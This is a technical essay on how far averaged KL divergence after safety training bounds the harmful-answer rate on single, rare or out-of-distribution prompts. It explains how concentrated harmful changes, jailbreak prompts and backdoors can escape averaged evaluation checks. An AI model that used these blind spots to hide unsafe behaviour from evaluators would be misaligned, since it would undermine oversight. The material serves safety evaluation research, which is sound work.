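# Averaged KL Divergence and Worst-Case Prompt Guarantees After Safety Training

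## What an averaged divergence measures after safety training

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of large language models use it to track how much training has changed a model. They compare the new model's answers with an earlier version's on each prompt in a test set and report the mean. A small mean is evidence that answers to similar prompts have changed little overall. It is much weaker evidence about rare prompts or prompts written to elicit a dangerous answer. This limitation matters most after safety training, which is meant to change how the model responds to such prompts.

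### Models, safety training and harmful answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for a given prompt x, a model is a probability distribution over all possible answers y. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the same definition.

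A model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model of this kind, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about a governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant, usually by combining imitation of sample answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

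Unlearning has the narrower aim of removing particular knowledge, such as private data or the details of a weapon. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) defines it as making a model much worse at reproducing the targeted material without making it worse at anything else.

The harmful-output probability h(x) is the probability that a model's sampled answer to prompt x is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) represents the possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a token and each leaf is a finished answer, so h(x) is the total probability of the harmful leaves. The method counts every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful leaves in any part of the tree gives a lower bound on h(x) without searching the whole tree.

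Each value of h(x) applies to only one exact wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a question in ordinary ways, as different users might, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### The divergence and its direction

Call the model before the training step the reference model, p, and the model after it the updated model, q. The per-prompt divergence is

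D(x) = KL(q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) = Σ_y q(y|x) · log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. D(x) is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and otherwise it is positive with no upper limit. The averaged divergence ε is the mean of D(x) over μ, the evaluation distribution that the test prompts come from.

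The KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose that, on some prompt, the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand samples and the updated model does so half the time, with no other differences between their answers. The divergence is 2.76 nats with the updated model first, as in D(x), and 0.69 nats with the reference model first. As the reference model's rate of harmful answers approaches zero, the divergence with the updated model first grows without limit, while the other never exceeds log 2, which is also about 0.69.

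Reinforcement learning researchers call the order in D(x) "reverse" KL and the opposite order "forward" KL. As Lambert explains, reverse KL heavily penalizes the new model for giving substantial probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Forward KL penalizes it for giving little probability to answers that were likely under the reference model. Reverse KL is therefore the more sensitive measure for a developer worried about new harmful answers, though one worried about lost skills has some reason to prefer forward KL.

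### Where the number arises

The most common source of an averaged divergence is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, and training the language model too hard against it can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Lambert describes this as the most popular form of restraint as of 2026. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective as expected reward minus β times the divergence, averaged over the training prompts, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in that objective caps the divergence on a single prompt, so training can move the model a long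 way wherever the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends different penalty strengths for different domains and notes that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better.

Unlearning methods use the divergence to preserve what the model should keep. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, includes a method that raises the model's error on the facts to forget while limiting the KL divergence between the original and updated models on a "retain set" of facts to keep. *TOFU* puts the original model first in the divergence, as do Wu and Zhou, while *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the updated model first.

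The third use of averaged divergence is to check that a model has kept its ordinary abilities. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) change a model's behavior by rescaling individual neurons, while limiting how far its output may drift on general-purpose text. On the small model Qwen3-4B, their method cut the success rate of attacks in the HarmBench safety test from 15.50% to 1.75% and lowered average ability by 1.11 points. Interventions that produced a larger divergence also tended to reduce ability more. Lambert reports a similar result from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that across several kinds of training, the averaged divergence on the new task's prompts closely tracked the loss of older skills (R² = 0.96).

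These results support using the average for its original purpose, since scores on ability tests are averages too. Its value for safety is less clear. Wu and colleagues call the divergence a proxy, not a guarantee, and their experiment gives reason for caution. Limiting drift in ordinary text still allowed a large change on harmful prompts, although in that case they wanted the change.

### Tokens, answers and units

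D(x) compares whole answers, but software usually works with one token at a time. An exact identity, the chain rule, connects the two:

D(x) = E_{y∼q(·|x)} Σ_t KL( q(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p(·|x, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the answer that precedes position t. The rule is to have the updated model write an answer, add up the divergences between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position given the text so far, and average the total over many answers. Amini and colleagues state the rule as a theorem and credit it to earlier work by Malagutti and colleagues.

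Because token divergences add up, a small divergence per token can be a large divergence per answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats. Answers sampled from the updated model are then, in geometric mean, e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely under that model as under the reference model. The per-token mean also doesn't show where in the answer the change occurs. A divergence of 5 nats at one position and zero at the other 499 gives the same mean of 0.01, and a single early position can decide whether the model refuses or complies.

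*Patcher* (2026), a method for repairing models that contain a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior), converts a limit on whole-answer divergence into a per-token limit. It sums the token divergences over each answer and limits the mean of that sum separately for safe and harmful prompts. Its proof then bounds the per-token mean, which can never exceed the sum and is at most the sum divided by m if every answer has at least m tokens. Converting a per-token limit into a limit on whole answers requires multiplying by the answer's length.

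Some KL divergence measurements cover only the first generated token, so they miss any change in the text after it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a way to fine-tune models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate. In one experiment, this method changed the model over a hundred times less on ordinary prompts than training directly against the risk did, as measured by KL divergence at the first token. But if a model nearly always opens its answer with a marker that starts a block of reasoning, the first token can hardly differ between two versions, even if the rest of the text differs a lot.

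Published divergences therefore differ in at least three respects:

| Source | Model placed first | Text compared | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | updated | the updated model's own answers | whole answer |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | updated | answers sampled during training | mean per token |
| *TOFU* | reference | fixed text from the retain set | mean per token |
| Wu and Zhou | reference | fixed text from the retain set | sum over tokens |
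| Yang and colleagues | updated | answers to retain-set prompts | whole answer |
| Wu and colleagues | reference | the reference model's continuations | whole continuation of set length |

The chain rule holds only when the model placed first in the divergence wrote the text. In the rows with fixed text, which comes from another source, the token divergences still show drift, but their sum is not the divergence between the two models' answers.

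Nobody can compute D(x) exactly for a modern model, because the sum covers infinitely many possible answers. The simplest estimate draws answers from the updated model and averages the logarithm of the ratio q(y|x)/p(y|x). This estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative when the sample is small, while a true KL divergence never is. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the main alternatives, including a corrected version whose terms are never negative and an exact calculation over the full vocabulary at each position.

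Amini and colleagues compared estimators of KL divergence on GPT-2, a small early language model that they had fine-tuned to write favorable film reviews. Over 512 prompts, with one sampled answer per prompt, the simple estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Calculating the divergence exactly at each position lowered the standard deviation to 0.11. The corrected version did far worse, averaging 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, partly because of numerical instability.

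The error of 0.16 is for a mean over 512 prompts. If the errors on different prompts are independent, it corresponds to an error of roughly 3.6 nats on a single prompt. A developer can therefore have an accurate estimate of ε but know little about D(x) for any one x. Sampling also tends to miss rare answers. Ten samples will usually not include an answer that the updated model gives 1% of the time.

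### Safe and unsafe reference models

The same value of D(x) can be good or bad news, depending on the model it starts from.

Suppose first that the reference is a base model without safety training, and that x is a jailbreak prompt, meaning a prompt written or searched for to make a safety-trained model give an answer it would normally refuse. The base model complies with x 99 times in 100. A lemma in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, shows that if the updated model gives only acceptable answers, D(x) is at least −log α(x), where α(x) is the reference model's probability of an acceptable answer. Here α(x) = 0.01, so D(x) must be at least 4.6 nats. A measured D(x) of 0.1 would mean that safety training had barely changed the model's answers to this prompt, and the updated model would still comply more than nine times in ten. A large D(x) would not show that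 the model is safe on x, since a model can move far from its reference and still comply in different words.

Now suppose that the reference is a safety-trained model and that the update came later, for instance when a customer fine-tuned it on harmless business data. Here a small D(x) is reassuring, because Pinsker's inequality then limits how much h(x) can have changed. *DataShield* (2026), which studies how innocent-looking training data can erode safety, uses the divergence this way, comparing fine-tuned models with the original safety-trained model token by token on the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. Models fine-tuned on the data it rated as low-risk stayed close to the original. However, a prompt that already defeated the original model will also defeat a new one that closely resembles it. A large D(x) is only a warning, since the update may have removed a refusal or taught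 the model to refuse in another style.

### Average, tail and worst-case promises

A developer can make three kinds of guarantee about D(x), or about h(x) itself. An average guarantee limits the mean over the evaluation distribution. Under a tail guarantee, at most a stated fraction of prompts exceeds a stated level of change or risk. A worst-case guarantee holds for every prompt in a stated set, however rare.

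An example from Schwarzer and Niekum shows how average, tail and worst-case guarantees differ. In it, a chat model reliably refuses dangerous requests, except that about one prompt in every hundred million will probably get a harmful answer. A test set of a million prompts will contain no such prompt about 99 times in 100, while a deployment that receives ten billion prompts will get about a hundred of them. Even if the model complies every time, these prompts add only 0.00000001 to its average rate of harmful answers, so almost any average guarantee still holds. A tail guarantee that allows one bad prompt in a million also holds, but a worst-case guarantee over all prompts fails because it allows none.

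What a worst-case guarantee covers depends on the stated set of prompts. A developer could check each prompt on a list of ten thousand and truthfully offer a worst-case guarantee for that list, but the guarantee would not cover paraphrases that aren't on it.

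## Theory: how large a change a small average allows on one prompt

A small averaged divergence ε limits the change in harm on a single prompt only indirectly. Finding the limit takes two calculations. The first converts the divergence on a prompt into the largest change in harm it allows. The second finds how much of the total divergence a single prompt, or a small class of prompts, can account for.

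### From divergence to harm on one prompt

Fix a prompt x, and let h_p and h_q be the probabilities that the reference and updated models give a harmful answer to it. D(x) compares the two models on every possible answer, but h depends only on whether the answer is harmful. Sorting the answers into a harmful group and a harmless group splits the divergence exactly:

D(x) = d(h_q ‖ h_p) + h_q · KL(q_harm ‖ p_harm) + (1 − h_q) · KL(q_safe ‖ p_safe)

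d(a ‖ b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here d is the KL divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes. The distributions q_harm and p_harm describe which harmful answer each model gives when it gives one, and q_safe and p_safe do the same for harmless answers. *ThinkSafe* derives this split for a general pair of groups. The last two terms are never negative, so d(h_q ‖ h_p) is at most D(x). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. d(h_q ‖ h_p) equals D(x) when the update changes only the total probability of harmful answers and keeps the relative probabilities of answers within each group the same.

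Pinsker's inequality turns this into a simple limit on the change in harm:

|h_q − h_p| ≤ sqrt(D(x)/2)

*ThinkSafe* proves Pinsker's inequality, d(a ‖ b) ≥ 2(a − b)², by fixing b and treating d(a ‖ b) as a function of a. The function and its slope are zero at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/(a(1 − a)), is at least 4, so integrating twice gives the inequality. The second derivative equals 4 only at a = 1/2 and is about 101 at a = 0.01, so the inequality is very loose for a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

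Suppose that h_p = 0.01 and D(x) = 0.02. Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 0.10, to h_q = 0.11. Solving d(h_q ‖ 0.01) = 0.02 gives the exact upper bound on h_q, about 0.036. With h_p = 0.5 and the same divergence, both bounds are 0.60. A developer who knows the reference model's harm rate should therefore use the exact bound.

Both bounds weaken as the divergence grows, and Pinsker's inequality allows any change once D(x) reaches 2 nats. Schwarzer and Niekum report mean first-token divergences on ordinary prompts of 1.35 nats for models trained with their method and 2.44 for models given standard supervised fine-tuning. On a prompt with h_p = 0.01, a divergence of 1.35 nats allows h_q to reach 0.44, and 2.44 nats allows 0.67. Divergences over whole answers are at least as large, so they allow at least as much change. But a bound that allows a large change is not evidence that one happened.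 In a check on 16 held-out prompts, the models with the smaller divergence answered normally 14 to 16 times, much like the original model, while the others did so at most 9 times.

### The bound on mean harm

Let H_p and H_q be the two models' mean harm rates over the evaluation distribution μ. Three inequalities connect them to ε:

|H_q − H_p| ≤ E|h_q − h_p| ≤ E sqrt(D(x)/2) ≤ sqrt(ε/2)

The first step holds because the size of an average change is at most the average size of the changes. The second step applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt. The third step uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the mean of the square roots is at most the square root of the mean because the square root is concave.

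*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) publishes this bound for companies that fine-tune a safety-trained model on a customer's data. Its method uses a second model, a guardrail, to rate the safety of partly finished answers. It trains the model to imitate passages the guardrail rates as safe and otherwise keeps it close to the original. The main theorem limits average harm to the original rate plus sqrt(2ε) plus the guardrail's worst-case miss rate. The proof gives a tighter term, sqrt(ε/2), which the paper acknowledges rounding up for tidiness. For ε = 0.01, the tighter term is 0.071 and the published one is 0.141. The guardrail term is unnecessary because sqrt(ε/2) already covers all harmful answers, including those the guardrail misses.

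Keeping ε small is hard. The paper's upper bound on ε is the training loss divided by the smallest weight on the KL penalty. That weight is close to zero wherever the guardrail is confident that a passage is safe, so the bound can be large. Training also applies the penalty to text from the customer's data, whereas ε is measured on answers that the updated model writes.

The bound can also be used to calculate a minimum divergence from measured harm. In the paper's hardest test, plain fine-tuning on entirely harmful data cut the share of safe answers on the HEx-PHI test set from 75.45% to 4.85%. That drop requires an averaged divergence of at least 1.16 nats on those prompts. With the paper's own method, the share was 72.12%.

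The same reasoning appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, where researchers first proved guarantees for the largest divergence and then used the average in practice. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that an update improves expected reward if it respects a penalty or limit based on the largest KL divergence at any state (for a language model, a state is a prompt plus the text so far). Its algorithm limits the average instead, which the paper calls a heuristic approximation, and the two versions performed similarly in experiments. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves a guarantee for the average by combining Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the same step for training under safety constraints. For language models, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a guarantee that uses the maximum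 over prompts and replaces that maximum with a batch average to make the computation practical. An average is a reasonable substitute when the goal is expected reward, which is itself an average, but it does not give a developer a guarantee about every prompt.

Averaging over a narrower set gives a more useful bound for that set. *NeuronGuard* (2026) averages only over unsafe prompts, and *Patcher* sets separate limits for safe and harmful prompts. In both cases, large numbers of ordinary prompts can't dilute a change on the harmful ones. The average over the harmful set can still be small, though, when a few prompts in it change a lot.

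### One divergence for prompts and answers together

The averaged divergence is also an ordinary KL divergence between two larger distributions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of tokens, states the chain rule for any sequence of random items. Treat the prompt as the first item and the answer as the second, and give both models prompts from the same distribution μ. Then

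KL(μ·q ‖ μ·p) = KL(μ ‖ μ) + E_{x∼μ} D(x) = 0 + ε

where μ·q is the distribution of prompt-and-answer pairs that results from drawing a prompt from μ and letting the updated model answer it. The prompts contribute nothing, since both models receive the same ones.

If we sort these pairs into harmful and harmless, we get d(H_q ‖ H_p) ≤ ε, an exact two-outcome bound on the mean harm rate. If the reference model's mean harm rate H_p is 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the updated model's mean rate H_q is at most 0.027. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities give a looser limit of 0.081.

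The joint form also implies that, with ε = 0.01, someone who knows both models perfectly and sees a single prompt and answer can identify which model wrote the answer at most 53.5% of the time. But divergence adds up over independent conversations, so a thousand of them have a total divergence of 10 nats, which is enough for the two models to have produced very different records.

### From the average back to one prompt

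Markov's inequality limits how many prompts can have a large divergence. Since D(x) is never negative, dropping all the prompts where it is below some level t can only lower the mean, and each remaining prompt contributes at least t. So

ε ≥ t · μ(D ≥ t), and therefore μ(D ≥ t) ≤ ε/t

where μ(D ≥ t) is the fraction of prompts whose divergence is at least t. With ε = 0.01, at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% can reach 10 nats. An averaged divergence thus gives a tail guarantee, although often a weak one.

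A similar argument applies to any class of prompts chosen in advance, such as questions about making a particular toxin. If the class makes up a fraction m of the evaluation distribution, the average divergence within the class can be as high as ε/m. In a test set of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, each prompt has m = 0.001, so an average of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on one of them.

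Prompts with zero mass contribute nothing to the average, so ε does not limit how much the model's behavior can change on them. These include every prompt missing from a fixed test list, or, for a broader distribution, anything it cannot produce, such as a string that an attacker's search program finds later. For prompts that are more common in use than in testing, the limit ε provides depends on the ratio of their density in use to their density in testing.

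No argument from ε alone can improve these limits, because an updated model can reach them. Suppose it differs from the original model only on a class of prompts with mass m = ε/t. On those prompts, it raises the total probability of harmful answers until the divergence is exactly t, while keeping the proportions among harmful answers and among harmless answers the same. The mean divergence is then m · t = ε, and every inequality in the argument becomes an equality. On prompts outside the evaluation distribution, the updated model can give harmful answers with certainty without changing ε.

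*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves a matching result for a different measure, which is how much fine-tuning lowers a model's log-probability of a known safe answer. Call this drop Z. Suppose the mean of Z has a limit b, and drops above some level τ > b are unacceptable. Proposition 2.1 shows that, for any fraction α with ατ < b, Z can satisfy the limit on its mean and still exceed τ on at least a fraction α of examples. In the proof, Z is slightly above τ with probability α and zero otherwise.

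Markov's inequality rules out fractions above b/τ, and the proposition shows that every smaller fraction is possible. Entesari and Fazlyab tolerate a drop of more than 0.1 on 5% of examples in their experiments. To guarantee this by limiting only the mean, a developer would have to keep the mean drop at or below 0.005. Entesari and Fazlyab instead use chance-constrained training, which directly limits the fraction of examples with such a drop.

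Their measure is also a signed average, so if fine-tuning makes some safe answers more likely, those gains cancel losses elsewhere. KL divergence does not have this weakness, because D(x) is never negative and a large change on one prompt always adds to ε.

### Raising harm from 0.01 to 0.90

Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability 0.01, and that an update raises this to 0.90 on a few prompts. The smallest possible divergence on each of them is

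0.90 · log(0.90/0.01) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.99) = 3.82 nats

Raising the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 90% on a prompt gives a divergence of 3.82 on that prompt, so an average divergence of 0.01 allows this change on 0.01/3.82 = 0.26% of prompts. Mean harm then rises by 0.89 × 0.0026, or about 0.0023, from 1% to 1.23%. Over a million conversations drawn from the same distribution, that is about 2,300 extra harmful answers, nearly all of them to the affected prompts.

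The same ε allows very different patterns of change:

| h before | h after | Least divergence per prompt (nats) | Largest share of prompts at ε = 0.01 | Rise in mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 6.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.62% | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 3.82 | 0.26% | 0.0023 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 7.96 | 0.13% | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.90 | 12.11 | 0.083% | 0.0007 |

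Spreading the change evenly over all prompts raises mean harm about seven times as much as concentrating it on 0.26% of them. The concentrated change is more dangerous if someone can find those prompts, but it is harder to detect from the mean. If a tester sampled one answer to each of 1,000 test prompts, it would raise the expected number of harmful answers from 10 to about 12, and chance alone moves that count by about 3 in either direction.

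Measuring the divergence may not reveal the change either. A sample of 100 prompts contains none from the affected 0.26% about 77% of the time. If the model is unchanged on all other prompts, the measured average is then zero, although the true ε is 0.01.

The last two rows show the effect of starting from a safer model. Cutting the reference model's harm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million reduces the share of prompts that can reach 0.90 by a factor of only about three, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's harm rate and the reference model's. To guarantee that no more than one prompt in a million rises from 0.01 to 0.90, ε would have to be about 0.0000038 nats or less.

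In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) estimate that raising the probability of a very rare outcome from r to a still small value α requires a KL divergence of about α · log(α/r) nats. In one of their calculations, a model produces a particular string of tokens 1% of the time, up from a probability of about e^−1340 in the original model, which requires 13.35 nats. Making a model produce one exact, very unlikely text can therefore require a large KL divergence. Making it give some harmful answer requires much less, since many different answers count and their combined probability is far higher.

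All these bounds on the mean depend on harm being a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If a developer instead scores answers by the damage they cause, with no upper limit, the mean may have no useful bound. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate. An arbitrarily small divergence then allows an arbitrarily large rise in the mean, because the updated model can give extreme answers only slightly more often and their scores are large enough to raise the mean that much. If the scores are light-tailed, the change in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

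The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared mostly light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) made reward scores heavy-tailed artificially and trained against them with a KL penalty. As the training reward rose, a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. Higher-order Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large probability ratios, produced a steadier relationship. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to doubt KL limits on how severe harm can be, but not the bounds above on how likely it is.

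### When safety training lowers harm on a few prompts

The calculation also applies to improvements. Suppose the reference model has no safety training and gives harmful answers to jailbreak prompts with probability 0.90, and safety training lowers this to 0.01. The least possible divergence per prompt is d(0.01 ‖ 0.90) = 2.22 nats, which is less than the 3.82 nats for the opposite change.

If jailbreak prompts make up 0.1% of the evaluation distribution, repairing all of them adds only 0.0022 nats to the average divergence ε. An average of 0.01 nats could therefore result from training that repaired every jailbreak prompt, or from training that did not improve any of them and only caused unrelated changes on other prompts.

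A small ε can prove that safety training failed if the test set contains many jailbreak prompts. If they make up 5% of the set, repairing all of them would require an ε of at least 0.11. A measured ε of 0.01 means their average divergence is at most 0.2 nats, so the updated model must still give harmful answers to them at least 67% of the time on average.

### The mixture of benign and harmful prompts in ThinkSafe

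*ThinkSafe* analyzes safety training on exactly such a mixture, with a share λ of harmful prompts and 1 − λ of benign ones. The method trains a model on its own answers after a safety filter has removed the unsafe ones. For harmful prompts, it first adds an instruction to refuse. The analysis measures how far these training targets are from the original model, and compares them with targets written by a larger teacher model. It proves that

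teacher's average divergence − self-generated average divergence = (1 − λ) · G_b + λ · (G_h − H)

G_b and G_h are the teacher's extra divergence on benign and harmful prompts, beyond the minimum that filtering requires. H is the extra divergence that the instruction to refuse causes on harmful prompts. The formula shows how averaging dilutes the change on harmful prompts. With λ = 0.1, G_b = 0.5, G_h = 0.2 and H = 2, the self-generated data has the lower average divergence by 0.27 nats, even though it is 1.8 nats further from the original model on harmful prompts. A developer may want that larger change on harmful prompts, but could not detect it from the average alone.

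To measure how well the trained model fits its target, let δ(x) be the KL divergence with the target first and the trained model second, the reverse of the order in D(x). Because the target never gives an answer that the filter rejects, the trained model gives one with probability at most 1 − e^(−δ(x)). For δ(x) = 0.02, this bound is about 0.02, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives 0.10. Measuring from a safe target therefore gives a much tighter bound than measuring from a model that is sometimes harmful. However, δ(x), like D(x), can exceed its average on a single prompt.

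For benign prompts, *ThinkSafe* proves that the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as correctness, changes by at most the filter's mean rejection rate plus the square root of half the mean δ. The filter rejected 0.74% of benign answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.01% from the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Even with a perfect fit, where δ is zero, the bound would allow the smaller model's accuracy to change by up to about 11 percentage points.

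The paper says its analysis does not show that training on a finite data set makes the fitting error small, or that the preserved behavior carries over to a different prompt distribution. The safety bound also defines safety by the filter's verdicts, so harmful answers that the filter accepts count as safe.

### Are trained networks smoother than these constructions?

The constructions above change a model on some prompts and leave it unchanged on all others. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that changes one answer usually changes answers to similar prompts too. Ordinary training may therefore not produce such isolated changes, even though the mathematics allows them.

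Smoothness limits the divergence at one prompt more tightly when more test prompts are nearby. Suppose that D(x) changes by at most L nats per unit of distance between prompts, under some suitable distance measure. If D(x) = t at one prompt, it must be at least t/2 at every prompt within a distance of t/(2L). If those neighbors make up a fraction m of the evaluation distribution, then t is at most 2ε/m. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1%, t is at most 2 nats. If the test set contains no prompts within that distance, smoothness adds no limit.

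The value of L for a real model has to be measured. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that ordinary rewording has a large effect, which suggests that behavior can change abruptly.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) faces the same objection in a related setting, where a model is trained to imitate fixed refusals and an attacker then supplies the first words of a compliant answer. The paper proves that two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal from that point and the other never does. If the models rarely begin an answer that way on their own, they also refuse almost equally often in ordinary use. The proof assumes that a model's next-token probabilities can vary independently from one piece of text to another. The paper therefore says that the result describes what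 the training objective determines, not how a network with shared parameters generalizes.

Their experiments provide some evidence on both sides. A version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had learned fixed refusals through adversarial training refused almost every harmful request when it wrote the whole answer itself. When the attacker supplied up to eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared, so the change it had learned was narrow. However, it complied in only a minority of these cases, and more often stopped or produced broken text.

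Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method had a broader effect. It trains the model on its own answers under attack, with a KL penalty on ordinary chat prompts to limit unwanted change. Even with this penalty, the same Qwen model's compliance with safe questions that resemble harmful ones fell from 84% to 31%. The effect of training on harmful requests spread to similar-looking harmless ones, as the smoothness argument would predict.

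Shared parameters can thus produce either a narrow change or a broad one. Only measurement can show which kind a particular update caused, and on which prompts.

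## Theory: what the average says when users' prompts differ from test prompts

The bounds so far limit the average change over the evaluation distribution μ, but users' prompts follow the deployment distribution ν. A small divergence on μ still limits the average change on ν if no kind of prompt is much more common in use than in testing.

### Reweighting the evaluation average

The density ratio w(x) = ν(x)/μ(x) is the number of times more likely prompt x is in deployment than in evaluation. If μ gives some probability to every prompt that ν can produce, any deployment average equals an evaluation average with weights w:

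E_{x∼ν} D(x) = Σ_x μ(x) · [ν(x)/μ(x)] · D(x) = E_{x∼μ}[ w(x) · D(x) ]

Let W be the largest value of w. Since D(x) is never negative, replacing every weight with W can only raise the result, so

E_{x∼ν} D(x) ≤ W · ε

Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities then limit the mean change in harm under ν to sqrt(Wε/2). This is often very loose, because it treats every prompt as if it had the largest ratio. The χ² divergence takes account of how common the large ratios are:

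χ²(ν‖μ) = E_μ[(w − 1)²] = E_μ[w²] − 1

The second equality holds because the mean of w under μ is 1. The χ² divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it limits the mean change in harm in three steps:

|E_ν[h_q − h_p]| ≤ E_μ[ w · |h_q − h_p| ]

≤ sqrt(E_μ[w²]) · sqrt(E_μ[(h_q − h_p)²])

≤ sqrt( (1 + χ²(ν‖μ)) · ε/2 )

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Squaring Pinsker's inequality gives (h_q − h_p)² ≤ D(x)/2 on each prompt, and averaging this over μ gives the third line.

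The χ² bound is never worse than sqrt(Wε/2), since E_μ[w²] equals the mean of w under ν, which cannot exceed W. But the bound applies only to harm. The same steps would bound the divergence in terms of the mean square of D(x), which can be huge even when ε is small.

### A rare class that becomes common

The earlier update, which raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.90, requires a KL divergence of at least 3.82 nats on each prompt it affects. Suppose it affects only one class of prompts, which makes up 0.0001 of the evaluation distribution but 0.1 of deployment. The averaged divergence is then at least 0.00038 nats in evaluation and 0.38 nats in deployment. The update adds about one harmful answer per 11,000 prompts in evaluation (0.000089) and about one per 11 in deployment (0.089).

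The density ratio is 1,000 inside the class and 0.9 outside it, so

E_μ[w²] = 0.0001 × 1,000² + 0.9999 × 0.9² ≈ 100.8

The χ² bound on the added harm is therefore sqrt(100.8 × 0.00038/2), or about 0.14, and the bound from the largest ratio is 0.44. The true value is 0.089.

A developer who knows the class shares and has measured the updated model's harm rate can get a better bound without using the divergence. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, find the worst deployment average consistent with a given evaluation average when the shares of several groups change but behavior within each group stays the same. They assign a harm rate of 1 to the group with the highest density ratio, then to the next highest, until they have used up the evaluation average.

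In the example, the updated model's harm rate in evaluation is 0.010089. If the model always responded harmfully to the rare class, that class would account for 0.0001 of this rate and would add 0.1 to the rate in deployment. The remaining 0.009989 would come from ordinary prompts and add about 0.009. The harm rate in deployment is therefore at most 0.109, and the true rate is 0.099. However, a developer who knew that this class would make up a tenth of traffic would do better to test it directly.

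### Prompts that evaluation could never contain

If deployment includes a prompt to which μ gives zero probability, the density ratio there is infinite. W and χ² are then infinite too, so neither bound gives a finite limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about measured harm. A model could be harmful only on a set of prompts that has almost no probability in testing and nearly all of it in deployment. A test with no harmful answers therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions.

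Part of the χ² bound survives if the developer knows how much traffic falls outside the test distribution. Call that share u. Harm is a probability, so these prompts can change the deployment average by at most u, and

|E_ν[h_q − h_p]| ≤ u + sqrt( E_μ[w²] · ε/2 )

If 1% of traffic is outside the test distribution, it adds at most 0.01 to the bound. That traffic can raise the average divergence by any amount, because D(x) on those prompts can be arbitrarily large. The share of traffic outside the test distribution, u, has to come from deployment records because it can't be determined from the test set.

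Real prompts differ measurably from test prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 prompts people sent to public chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Because the real prompts came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from actual attacks.

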